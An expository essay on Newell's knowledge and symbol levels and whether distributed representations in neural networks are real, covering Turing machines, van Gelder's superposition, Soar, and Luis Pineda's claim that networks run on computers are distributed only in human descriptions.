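# Newell's knowledge level and symbol level, and what they say about distributed representations in neural networks

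## Computer levels, and local and distributed representation

In the early 1980s Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, distinguished two levels for describing a computer system. The knowledge level covers what the system knows and wants, and the symbol level covers the data structures and programs that hold and use that knowledge. Neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units and learn from examples, fit this scheme less easily because no single part of a trained network seems to hold any single piece of knowledge. Some researchers conclude that a network is another way of running symbols, and others that it needs its own level of description. The computer scientist Luis Pineda has argued that a network running on an ordinary computer is distributed only in how people describe it.

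### One machine, several descriptions

A computer adding 3 and 4 can be described at several levels. An engineer with a probe finds high voltages on some wires, low voltages on others, and transistors that switch between the two. This description contains no numbers, and its laws are those of electricity. If each high voltage is read as a 1 and each low one as a 0, the same machine can be described as a set of registers, which are short rows of cells that hold one bit each. One register holds 0011, another holds 0100, and a moment later a third holds 0111. The laws at this level are rules of logic for combining bits. To a programmer, the same event is the execution of a line such as "total = total + price", where the total was 3 and the price was 4.

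All three descriptions are true of the machine at once, and each leaves out detail that the one beneath it contains. The line of program does not specify a register, so it can run on a different chip. Computer scientists say that the circuits implement the registers and the registers implement the program. Sometimes only a lower level can explain what happens. If the last cell of the third register sticks at 0, the total comes out as 6, and reading the program will not reveal why.

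More levels can be added on top of these. A program can imitate a second computer, called a virtual machine, whose registers and instructions exist only as data in the first. A neural network on an ordinary computer is much like a virtual machine, since its units and connections are numbers that a program keeps updating.

The barest model of a machine that follows a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936 to make the idea of a mechanical procedure exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives its parts. There is an endless tape, which consists of squares that carry one symbol each. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A transition table lists, for each pairing of state and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Nothing else affects what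 the machine does. On a tape full of 0s, these two rows are enough to print 0101 and so on without end:

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | right | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | right | A |

A Turing machine can also add 3 and 4, once people agree on how the tape represents numbers. In one convention, a number is written as a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number. The tape then starts with four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, moves back to the left end and erases another 1. Eight 1s remain, which represent 7. Nothing in the transition table refers to numbers, and the eight 1s represent 7 only under this convention.

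Most computer scientists accept that for every computable problem some Turing machine computes the answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this thesis concerns what machines can compute and leaves open how they do it. Therefore, even if a Turing machine reproduced every output of a neural network, that would not show that the network works by reading and writing symbols.

### Local and distributed codes

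Each square of Turing's tape holds one symbol, and an ordinary computer memory likewise keeps each item at its own address. *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), describes another way to store things in networks of simple units. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit helps represent many things, whereas in a local representation one unit stands for each thing.

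Three animals and three units are enough to show the difference. A 1 means a unit is active, and a 0 means it is inactive. The last two columns show the patterns when the first unit fails and stays at 0.

| Animal | Local | Distributed | Local, unit 1 dead | Distributed, unit 1 dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 100 | 110 | 000 | 010 |
| Otter | 010 | 011 | 010 | 011 |
| Bat | 001 | 101 | 001 | 001 |

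In the local code, the damage gives the duck the same pattern as no animal at all and leaves the otter and the bat unchanged. In the distributed code, no animal is lost in this way, but two patterns become ambiguous. The duck's becomes 010, which is one digit away from both the duck's original pattern and the otter's. The bat's becomes 001, which is equally close to the bat's original pattern and the otter's. A decoder that chose the nearest original pattern would have to guess for two of the three animals, so a code this small is hardly robust. Still, the three resulting patterns differ from one another, so a decoder that could adjust to the damage would recover every animal. With more units per animal, losing one would seldom leave a pattern as close to a wrong animal as to the right one.

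Hinton and colleagues measured the effect in a larger network that linked 20 three-letter words to meanings. It had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for features of meaning, and they picked each word's features at random. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one of the middle units typically caused a few more errors on several words and did not make the network fail completely on any one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word.

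A distributed code can be ambiguous when two animals appear together. In the distributed code, a duck and an otter switch on all three units, but so do a duck and a bat. In the local code, 110 unambiguously means a duck and an otter. The same state, 110, therefore stands for two animals in the local code but only one in the distributed code, and no one could tell which by inspecting the units alone.

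"Distributed" therefore describes a relation. In his teaching slides, *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Geoffrey Hinton defines the term by how two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons, map onto each other, with many neurons serving each concept and each neuron serving many concepts. He compares it to calling an object "moving", which also makes sense only relative to something else. He adds that each neuron must represent something, and that the representation of that thing is local. Suppose the first unit stands for flying, the second for swimming and the third for having fur. A duck flies and swims, an otter swims and has fur, and a bat flies and has fur. The code is then local for the three features and distributed for the three animals. To ask whether a network is distributed, one has to name both the parts that do the representing and the things they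 represent.

### Spread out or superposed

In a 1991 analysis summarised in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished at least two meanings of "distributed". One is that a representation is extended, which means only that each item uses many units. For example, if each animal has two units of its own, the duck could be 110000, the otter 001100 and the bat 000011. If one unit fails, half of that animal's pattern survives and resembles no other animal's. Resistance to damage, which people often count among the benefits of distribution, therefore requires only that representations be extended. Extension also does not distinguish neural networks from ordinary computers, which commonly use eight bits to store a plain English letter in a text file.

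Van Gelder's stronger idea is superposition, in which the same resources represent different items. His doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), treats this as the essence of distribution, with a single point in the space of possible representations representing many contents at once.

One set of connections can store more than one association. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two connections. The network has to learn that the input (1, 1) should give 4 and the input (1, −1) should give 2. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 satisfy both, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Both weights help store both associations, so raising w₁ to 5 to change the first output to 6 also changes the second from 2 to 4. Hinton and colleagues described distributed memory in the same way. Each connection strength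 helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular item is stored.

The way their word network relearned after damage is better evidence of superposition than its tolerance of damage. They added noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network with a few words left out. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially, although words and meanings were paired at random and the retrained words gave no information about the others. Merely spreading each item over several units cannot produce this effect, since repairing the duck's units in the six-unit code would not improve the representation of the otter.

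This second sense, superposition, is the one that matters for relating Newell's levels to neural networks. The two weights in the example do not stand for one thing each, as a program's data structures normally do. Yet a computer running the example would still store the 3 and the 1 in memory cells with separate addresses.

Superposition comes in degrees, and it does not sharply distinguish neural networks from other systems. LibreTexts notes that older symbolic models which define concepts by sets of shared features also superpose them, as when "flies" is a feature of both the duck and the bat. Even a register uses the same eight cells for different numbers, but it holds only one at a time, whereas the pair of weights holds two associations at once.

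Researchers who study the internals of present-day networks use "superposition" more narrowly. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023), which has the same title as the 1986 chapter, divides distributed codes into composition and superposition. Composition builds the code for an object out of independent features. Superposition packs unrelated items densely into few units, as when four bits represent sixteen numbers. The animal code is an example of composition in Olah's sense, but it is already mildly superposed in van Gelder's wider sense, which is the one that matters for the argument about levels.

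### Marr's three levels

Several parties to that argument use a different set of levels, which the vision scientist David Marr (1982) explained with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods does not matter. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, including a way of writing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure, such as carrying. The implementational level is the physical device. The same algorithm can run in very different materials, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that played tic-tac-toe.

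Marr held that the three levels are only loosely coupled, so some facts need explaining at just one or two of them. Marr and Poggio had counted four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Newell among those who would divide the algorithmic level into the algorithms and the architecture that runs them. The same paper observes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, which makes it harder to sort the two camps neatly by level.

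### The dispute

Newell and Herbert Simon held that a physical symbol system, a machine that builds and transforms expressions made of symbols, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in Chauvet, 2018, *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*). When connectionism, which explains intelligence by networks of many simple connected units, revived in the 1980s, it cast doubt on whether such a system was necessary. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that the networks' only worthwhile role was to implement a symbol system, while Paul Smolensky defended a separate subsymbolic level, whose units are finer than concepts. For a long time the symbolic side could also point to how little the networks achieved. That argument no longer holds, because deep learning has finally achieved what connectionism promised, as Rothschild (2026) observes in *The New Associationism*,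 but the dispute over explanation continues. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) maintains that the debate was never about whether a network could behave systematically, and that only a symbolic analysis explains why a system that handles some sentences also handles related ones. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report that they could replace the internal vectors of several networks with ones built from explicit symbolic structures, and that the networks' behaviour hardly changed.

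Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, place symbolic systems at Marr's computational level, where they characterise the problems that minds and machines solve, and neural networks at the algorithmic level, where they describe how minds and machines solve them. The example of the adding computer makes this proposal attractive, since nobody argues over whether the computer is really circuits or really a program. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted symbols in the workings of the mind as well as in the statement of its problems, so the two sides still disagree about the algorithmic level. This leaves open whether two descriptions of one system at different levels can both be right and, if they can, whether that ends the dispute.

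## Newell's view: knowledge is a real level of a system

Newell (1980) presented *The Knowledge Level* in August 1980 as the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *AI Magazine* printed it in 1981 and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982. Newell observed that the field had a clear notion of representation, as a data structure together with the procedures that read and write it, but only a loose notion of knowledge, as whatever a representation had. About 80 people had replied to a recent questionnaire on the subject, and they agreed on no question of substance. Newell proposed that knowledge belongs to a level of its own, directly above the symbol level. He meant this as a scientific hypothesis, which could turn out to be false.

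### What makes a level

Newell defined a level by its medium, its components and two kinds of law. The medium is what the system processes, and the components do the processing. Laws of composition govern how components fit together, and laws of behaviour determine what the assembled system does.

Newell's hierarchy starts with the device level, where the medium is electrons and magnetic domains. The next levels up are the circuit level, with voltages and currents, and the logic level, with bits. The upper part of the logic level is the register-transfer level, where the medium is whole rows of bits. The symbol level, which Newell also calls the program level, is above that. He put a configuration level to one side, which covers only the amounts of data that pass between processors and memories. He thought it was hardly a true level because it has no full set of laws of behaviour.

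The table sets the new level beside the two below it.

| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Digital system | Computer | Agent |
| Medium | Rows of bits | Symbols and expressions | Knowledge |
| Components | Registers, functional units | Memories, operations | Goals, actions, body |
| Laws of composition | Transfer paths | Designation, association | None |
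| Law of behaviour | Logical operations | Step-by-step interpretation | Principle of rationality |

Newell held that each level needs two definitions. One uses only that level's own terms, so a programmer can learn what "total = total + price" does from a manual that never mentions registers. The other reduces the level to the one below, which for the same line of code means specifying which registers hold the numbers and which circuit adds them. Newell considered neither definition more fundamental, but the two must agree.

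In a real machine, the levels agree only approximately. When a stuck cell makes 3 and 4 add up to 6, the result violates the laws of the program running on the circuit. Newell accepted this as normal, since every level is an approximation and faults at a lower level cause behaviour that cannot be explained at the higher one.

### An agent and its law

The system at the knowledge level is an agent. It has knowledge, goals and a body, which Newell treats for simplicity as a set of possible actions. A goal is knowledge about a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. The law of behaviour is the principle of rationality: an agent that knows that an action leads to one of its goals will select that action.

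People rely on this law constantly. In one of Newell's examples, someone waiting at a restaurant is puzzled that a friend has not arrived, because the friend knows where the restaurant is and said she would come. The person waiting expects her to arrive because of what she knows and wants, and doesn't need a theory of her brain to do so.

To "select" an action here means to add it to a set of candidates, from which the agent takes one. Newell needed the set because several actions may lead to one goal, and an agent may have several goals. He added an auxiliary principle for each case. Under the *equipotence of acceptable actions*, if two actions lead to a goal, the agent selects both. Under the *preference of joint goal satisfaction*, an agent with two goals keeps only the actions it has selected for both.

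Suppose Ana has to catch a train on a wet morning. She has three goals, and she knows which actions will achieve each.

| Ana's goal | Actions she knows will achieve it |
|---|---|
| Reach the station by noon | Taxi, bus, walk |
| Spend less than £5 | Bus, walk |
| Stay dry | Taxi, bus |

Under equipotence, each goal's set includes every action listed for that goal. Joint satisfaction then keeps only the actions that appear in every set. Only taking the bus and walking satisfy both of the first two goals, and walking doesn't satisfy the third, so Ana takes the bus.

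Practical limits change what an agent selects only if the agent knows about them. If the bus drivers are on strike and Ana has not heard, she still selects the bus under the principle of rationality, and an observer who knows about the strike can predict that she will wait at the stop in vain.

This prediction does not depend on how Ana works inside, and Newell defined the agent to ensure this. At the lower levels, engineers produce varied behaviour by assembling a few kinds of component in different ways. At the knowledge level, an agent always has the same parts, which cannot be combined into a more complex agent. Its knowledge has no size limit and no format, and it never forgets what it knows. All the variety in its behaviour comes from the content of its knowledge and goals.

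The principle of rationality also works differently from the laws of lower levels. In a circuit, each component responds to its own inputs, and the behaviour of the whole results from these local effects. The principle of rationality connects knowledge, goals and actions directly, without specifying any mechanism. Newell compared it with Fermat's principle in optics, which predicts a light ray's path from the fact that it takes the least time. Physicists can also explain the same path by local causes, and the two explanations do not conflict. Newell noted that the comparison is limited, because Fermat's principle picks out an extreme value, whereas the principle of rationality contains no notion of a best action.

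### Where the law gives no answer

If Ana hears about the strike, the bus no longer appears in any of the three rows. A taxi would keep her dry but costs too much, and walking is free but would get her wet. No remaining action serves every goal, so the two auxiliary principles cannot determine what she does.

Newell's remedy was to let goals include preferences. If Ana would rather stay dry than save money, she takes the taxi. Uncertain outcomes require additions, such as a rule to choose the action with the highest expected value or the smallest possible loss. Economists and decision theorists had already worked out many such rules, but Newell denied that they would ever produce a principle that always determines the action. One can assign an agent a complete ranking of all possible outcomes, which determines every choice. Newell considered this a way of giving up, because the agent's knowledge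 of its surroundings then no longer connects its actions to its goals.

His main example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king forces his daughter's lover to open one of two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman whom he must marry. The princess learns which door is which and that the woman is her chief rival. She signals to her lover to open a particular door, and the story ends before he sees what is behind it. We could not work out which door she chose even from a complete account of what she knew and wanted. Something in her determined her choice, but a description at the knowledge level need not include it.

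The knowledge level leaves whole ranges of behaviour unexplained, which Newell called *radical incompleteness*. Explaining that behaviour requires going down to the symbol level. By contrast, a full description of a program or a circuit, with its starting state and inputs, determines everything it will do. People mix the two levels in everyday life when they expect a friend to act on what she knows but allow that she may have forgotten it.

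Newell used the same idea to answer an old objection from philosophy. His theory implies that an agent who knows some logical statements also knows everything that follows from them. No person knows all the consequences of a set of axioms, and philosophers had rejected similar theories for this reason. Newell replied that the knowledge level is an approximation, which is good for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms but poor for predicting whether they remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He admitted that anyone can escape any counterexample by calling a theory approximate. He thought his reply was still sound because a theory of memory and search at the symbol level can explain the failures, so the reply depends on how good that theory is.

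### Why nobody can point to the knowledge

Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. This defines knowledge by what it does and leaves open what it is made of.

Newell explained the idea with a diagram of an observer and an agent who share an environment. The observer ascribes knowledge and goals to the agent and predicts its actions from them. The agent actually contains a symbol system, which selects actions as if the agent had that knowledge and those goals. The observer is an agent too, and its own symbol system works out what someone with that knowledge and those goals would do. Usually the observer does this by imagining itself in the agent's place. To predict Ana's choice, for example, the observer considers what it would do on a wet morning with £5 to spend. Both have knowledge,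 but neither contains a physical structure that is the knowledge.

The knowledge level differs most from the other levels in how it is physically realized. A bit is a voltage in a register, and a symbolic expression occupies specific memory cells. Knowledge corresponds to both data structures and the processes that use them to select actions, so no set of memory cells holds it alone.

Newell's argument for this begins with a chess position. A player who wants to win may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it still could if the bishop moved, and so on with no obvious end. Newell argued that although the player and the position are both finite, an observer who does not know how the player thinks cannot set a limit in advance on which of these facts the player will find. He concluded that a table of all the knowledge would have to be infinite.

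That conclusion is too strong for chess. Under rules that force a draw after enough repetition, the game has a finite number of possible continuations, so a big enough table could in principle list every fact that matters to a move. The argument shows only that an observer cannot say where the list would stop. Arithmetic is a better example for Newell's purpose. A Turing machine with a handful of rows in its table can add any two whole numbers, though the table contains no sums, and a full list of what the machine "knows" about addition would be infinite.

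The definition matters for neural networks, where nobody can point to a given piece of knowledge. By Newell's account, nobody can do so in an ordinary computer either. One can find a symbolic expression in particular memory cells, but that expression belongs to the symbol level. The two weights that jointly store two associations therefore raise no difficulty for the knowledge level. They do raise one for the symbol level, because it is unclear whether anything in such a network corresponds to a symbolic expression.

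### Knowledge and access

Newell summed up the relation between the two levels as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation encodes knowledge and provides a way to retrieve it. Two representations may hold the same knowledge but differ greatly in the time and effort needed to retrieve each part of it.

A puzzle he mentions elsewhere in the address illustrates this. It asks whether dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A program that represents the problem as ways of laying dominoes has to search an enormous number of arrangements. A program that represents only the colours of the squares can answer immediately. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. The impossibility follows from the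 layout of the board in both cases, so the two representations are equivalent at the knowledge level and differ only in the access they give to that knowledge.

The slogan also explains how programmers talk. When they say that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know about repeated positions, they mean that its present procedures could never find the right move from its present data, however long they ran. If the program could find the move, but only after a thousand years, Newell would say that it had the knowledge but lacked usable access to it.

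### What a symbol has to do

In describing the knowledge level, Newell assumed that an agent's knowledge is about something. He acknowledged that the level does not explain how this is possible, and he left the explanation partly to the symbol level and partly to the mechanisms beneath it.

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975) had already described physical symbol systems. Their symbols are physical patterns that combine into expressions, and their processes create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. If the expression designates a process, the system can *interpret* the expression by carrying out the process.

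A memory address is the clearest example of designation. Suppose cell 12 contains the number 40, and a list of facts about otters begins at cell 40. A program that reads cell 12 can go to cell 40 and use what it finds there. The number 40 has nothing to do with otters, and the program can designate another list by changing it. Newell and Simon traced the idea to the list-processing languages of 1956, in which lists held the addresses of other lists, and colleagues at the time kept asking which list held the data.

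They also require that any symbol can designate any expression, and that the system has expressions for all the processes it can perform. The system must be able to create and change expressions freely, the expressions must last until something changes them, and there must be practically no limit on their number. An ordinary computer meets these conditions, except that its memory is finite. It is much less clear that the three-unit animal code does, because the duck's pattern 110 contains the duck's features themselves instead of an address where a program could look them up. A larger network might still use one pattern to reach information stored elsewhere, and the definition of designation is loose enough to allow that.

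The *physical symbol system hypothesis* is Newell and Simon's claim that a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that any intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon stressed that this was an empirical claim, which nobody could prove by logic. They supported sufficiency with twenty years of programs, including chess programs that had progressed from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. They supported necessity with models of human problem solving and the lack of any specific rival hypothesis. They argued that behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had never shown how their proposed mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

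Deep learning has since provided the competing account of intelligence that was missing, so the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system can be true only if trained networks are themselves symbol systems.

### Is the level really there?

Newell insisted that levels are not "just a point of view", basing this on a difference between levels and ordinary abstractions. One can ignore any object's appearance and consider only its mass, but only some circuits can be described as logic, so whether a circuit has a logic level is a fact about the circuit. In a music amplifier, for instance, the voltage varies smoothly. An engineer could count everything above two volts as a 1 and everything below as a 0, but the resulting digits would obey no rules of logic and would not determine what the amplifier did next.

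He added that people cannot create levels at will. A useful level depends on a technology, by which he meant a routine way to turn a specification into a working system. Whether such a technology can exist depends on the physical world.

This argument is strong for the logic level but weaker for the knowledge level. We can test whether the rules of logic correctly predict a circuit's next state, but the principle of rationality often predicts nothing, and when it predicts wrongly, an observer can explain the error away by ascribing another goal. If Ana walks to the station in the rain, for example, the observer can suppose she wanted the exercise. If observers can ascribe goals this freely, even a falling stone could count as an agent that wants to reach the ground and knows the way.

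Newell's theory has a partial defence against the stone example. An agent's knowledge is mostly about an environment that the observer can also inspect, and its goals are fairly stable, so the observer cannot invent new ones for each occasion. If someone puts a table under the stone, the stone will stop there, whereas an agent that wanted to reach the ground would roll off the edge. How much of a system's behaviour follows from one stable set of knowledge and goals is therefore a fact about the system. But it is a matter of degree, and Newell thought the knowledge level useful for describing all computer programs and even single components of them. This makes the knowledge level far less selective than the logic level, so it is harder to defend the claim that the two exist in the same sense.

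Others have not adopted Newell's view. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance applies to much the same systems but makes the level depend on the observer, and Luis Pineda later tied knowledge to the people who interpret a machine. Most readers ignored the question. Basden (2001), in *The Knowledge Level*, a review with the same main title as Newell's address, reports that the address had 328 citations by May 2001 but had prompted surprisingly little discussion of the notion itself. Basden also quotes a late retrospective in which Newell regretted that "no one has taken seriously" the proposition that people did not invent the level. Young and West, in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, draw on pragmatist philosophy to defend a middle position, in which the level's reality depends on its practical effects and therefore on the context. This fits Newell's examples well but gives up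 his claim that the level exists regardless of anyone's purposes.

### How close Soar came

By 1990 Newell had adopted this definition of intelligence: "A system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level ..." (quoted in Augusto, 2021, *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*). A perfectly intelligent system would use everything it knows whenever it bears on a goal. No physical system with limited time and memory can do that across a wide range of goals.

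Oddly, this definition would make a thermostat perfectly intelligent if it always acted on the one thing it knew. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) therefore measure generality separately, as the range of goals, knowledge and interactions a system can have, so the thermostat scores high for intelligence but very low for generality.

Their paper applies the definition to Soar, a program they were developing as an architecture for general intelligence. An architecture here is the fixed machinery that runs a symbol level. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if–then rules. Whenever a rule's conditions match the contents of a temporary working memory, the rule adds its results to that memory. If the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse and searches for a solution. It then stores the outcome as a new rule,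 a process called chunking, so it doesn't have to repeat the search.

Soar can thus access the same knowledge in two ways. It can match rules, which is fast but limited, or it can search, which is slow but can retrieve anything in the system's knowledge level given sufficient resources. Chunking makes knowledge that previously required search available through rule matching. In Newell's terms, Soar may know no more after chunking than before, but it comes closer to the knowledge level because it can use more of what it knows in the time available.

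Rosenbloom and his co-authors judged that Soar adequately handled knowledge of how to act, since they had partly designed it for that. They found significant problems with its knowledge of past events and of facts about the world. In one task using pairs of nonsense syllables, Soar had to learn to answer "bej" when given "gaf". While learning the pair, it used the letter b to look up "bej", and chunking made that letter a condition of the new rule. Soar had therefore stored the association, but could not retrieve it in a test that supplied only "gaf", because the rule also required the first letter of the answer. The remedy was to store a partial description of the answer, such as its first letter, and then use that description to find the whole word.

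Rosenbloom and colleagues also concluded that the most important remaining work was to show how Soar's mechanisms approximate the principle of rationality when time and memory are limited. That is a considerable gap for a system designed with the knowledge level in mind. It also shows how demanding the definition is, since a system that stores the right facts must also be able to use them.

### Neural circuits below the symbols

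In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell placed neural networks in his scheme by their speed. Neural circuits operate in roughly 10 milliseconds, while recognisably cognitive behaviour takes about a second. Rational behaviour, which the knowledge level describes best, takes minutes to hours.

If each step takes 10 milliseconds, a circuit can perform only about 100 successive steps per second. The brain therefore cannot recognise an object by a method that needs thousands of successive steps, though it can do many things at once. Connectionists have used the same arithmetic to argue for their parallel models.

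Newell argued that a human being is a symbol system, and he put access to symbols at around 10 milliseconds, the time scale of neural circuits. In his theory of the mind, these circuits support the symbol level much as registers do in a computer, without competing with it. He also argued that the constraints on cognition weaken as the time span grows. Someone who has an hour to choose a route can use most of what they know, and the speed of their neurons hardly affects the choice. Psychologists could take this as a reason to study neurons, because the constraints are tightest there, or as a reason to ignore them. Newell and his colleagues mostly worked at the higher levels. *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, by Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, explicitly leaves connectionist architectures out of its survey.

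Newell defines knowledge only in terms of behaviour, so his definition does not settle whether neural circuits must support symbols, which connectionists dispute. A network whose actions followed from its knowledge and goals would have knowledge in his sense, whatever its connections were like. The hypothesis that a symbol level must lie directly beneath the knowledge level is separate, and testing it requires looking inside the network.

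## Pineda's view: networks are distributed in human descriptions and local in the program

Most neural networks run on ordinary computers, so they have a symbol level beneath them in the program that runs them. Luis Pineda, a computer scientist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, used this fact to argue in *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (2018) that such networks only simulate distributed representation, and he adapted Newell's levels to express this conclusion. He developed the adaptation in a 2019 preprint, *The Mode of Computing*, and published a revised version under the same title in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2024.

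### Determinacy of format

Pineda starts from a property he finds implicit in the Turing machine, which he calls determinacy of format. Each symbol written on the tape belongs to only one word. A word here is any string that stands for one basic concept, and its individual letters mean nothing. A sentence uses the cells of its words, but two words never share a cell, so one can erase or move a word and leave the others intact. One can also break a sentence into words and work out its meaning from their meanings and how they combine. Pineda compares such a memory to a chest of drawers.

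A crossword lacks determinacy. If DUCK runs across the grid and CAT runs down from its third letter, the two words share a C, so erasing CAT also removes a letter from DUCK. Pineda calls a representation distributed exactly when its format lacks determinacy. A word can therefore fill many cells and still count as local, as long as no other word uses any of them. This definition is close to van Gelder's superposition.

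Each cell on a Turing machine's tape belongs to one word, even if the machine has several permitted moves or a sentence on the tape is ambiguous. Determinacy in this sense therefore does not depend on whether the machine's next move is certain.

Determinacy comes from how people use the tape. A transition table contains no rule about words, so a machine that reads CARTON could treat the first four letters as CART and the last three as TON, sharing the T. Pineda describes determinacy as an assumption and a convention. Ordinary programs usually follow it because each variable has its own place in memory, but a program doesn't have to.

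### The argument in five steps

Pineda's argument runs as follows.

1. On a Turing machine's tape, each written symbol belongs to one word only, so the format is local.
2. Engineers specify neural networks as computable functions and run them as ordinary programs, on computers that are practical versions of the Turing machine.
3. At the symbol level, a network's representations are therefore local.
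4. The distributed property appears in the text, formulas and labelled diagrams with which people interpret the network.
5. The program therefore only simulates distribution, and the network is a virtual machine that runs on a Turing machine.

Suppose a computer stores the two weights from the earlier network, 3 and 1, which jointly store two associations, at addresses 20 and 21. The program fetches each weight, multiplies it by an input and adds the results. A programmer can replace the 3 with a 5 without changing address 21. The program contains no reference to associations or to the weights they share. The sharing becomes visible only when someone writes down the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and works out what each weight contributes. For Pineda, the sharing belongs to that person's description of the program, while the memory contains two numbers at separate addresses.

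The argument is persuasive largely because connectionism has changed. Its founders described large numbers of simple, interacting units that all work at the same time. Pineda points out that a computer running a network does not use such units. A processor does arithmetic on tables of numbers, as it would in any engineering calculation. The graphics chips that run today's networks do many of these operations at once, but they also fetch the numbers from memory addresses.

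Pineda also says that networks are Turing machines, and he cites proofs that networks with feedback connections can compute whatever a Turing machine can. These proofs add little to his case, since he insists that machines that compute the same functions may compute them differently. His argument depends on how engineers actually run networks, and on whether storing the weights in separate cells makes a representation local when no single weight stands for a concept.

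### Knowledge moves to the interpreter

Pineda puts human descriptions at the top of Newell's hierarchy. In his version, the knowledge level is human knowledge. It consists of the interpretations that people give to a machine's symbols, which they express in language, diagrams and informal descriptions. The machine contains the symbol level and everything beneath it.

His main reason is that a Turing machine manipulates signs without interpreting them. The string 111 means three if people read it as a tally, seven in binary and one hundred and eleven in decimal. People also decide where on the tape a result begins and in which direction to read it. Similarly, a clock shows people the time but has no concept of it. Pineda concludes that there is "no computation without representation and interpretation", and that computers know no more than pens or printing presses do.

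On this view, whether a device computes depends partly on what people do with it. A flip-flop, the two-state circuit that stores one bit, works the same way in a computer and in a control device. Pineda counts it as part of a computer only if people interpret what the whole circuit produces.

Pineda supports the change with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. The answers make sense to readers outside, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers. In Pineda's terms, everything the person does happens at the symbol level, and the person represents nothing at the knowledge level. Pineda sides with what Searle called "weak AI", the view that computers are always in this position, over "strong AI", the view that they can understand.

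The Chinese Room cannot support all of Pineda's argument, whether or not Searle was right about understanding. The person in the room handles ordinary, local symbols and still fails to understand them. If the example shows that meaning exists only in interpreters, it shows this for local symbols as much as for distributed ones, so it gives no reason to think that a network's distribution is less real than a program's symbols. Pineda has to rely on determinacy of format to support that claim.

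The table compares the two versions of the knowledge level.

| | Original theory | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge it is | The system's | That of the people who interpret the system |
| Law of behaviour | Principle of rationality | None stated |
| Level directly below | Symbol level | Mode of computing, of which the symbol level is one kind |
| Reducible to the level below | Yes | No |

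Pineda also equates Marr's computational level with human knowledge and Marr's algorithmic level with the symbol level. He places the choice of programming language at the implementational level, because the same algorithm could run in another language. One could also place the addresses where a program stores a network's weights at that level, for the same reason. The fact that the weights have separate addresses would then reveal little about the algorithm.

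### Why the argument needs a different knowledge level

Newell wrote of an agent's knowledge that "there is no notion of how knowledge is held", and he assigned encoding to the symbol level. "Distributed" describes how a system holds what it knows. In Newell's terms, calling a network distributed at the knowledge level makes no more sense than asking whether Ana's wish to stay dry is in binary or decimal. The fourth step of the argument therefore requires Pineda's reinterpretation.

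Even with the reinterpretation, the fourth step is easy to misread. An engineer who knows that two associations share their weights knows something about a distributed representation, but that knowledge need not be distributed. If the engineer is right, something must make the description true. Pineda answers that the engineer is describing a machine that the computer only simulates.

Newell's text suggests another answer, because he counted the processes that use a data structure as part of the representation. He even allowed that one could describe a representation entirely by the inputs and outputs of its reading and writing procedures, and treat the data structure as a "mythical story". By that standard, one cannot determine how the small network represents its two associations by inspecting addresses 20 and 21 alone. One also has to consider the procedure, which uses both weights for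 every answer.

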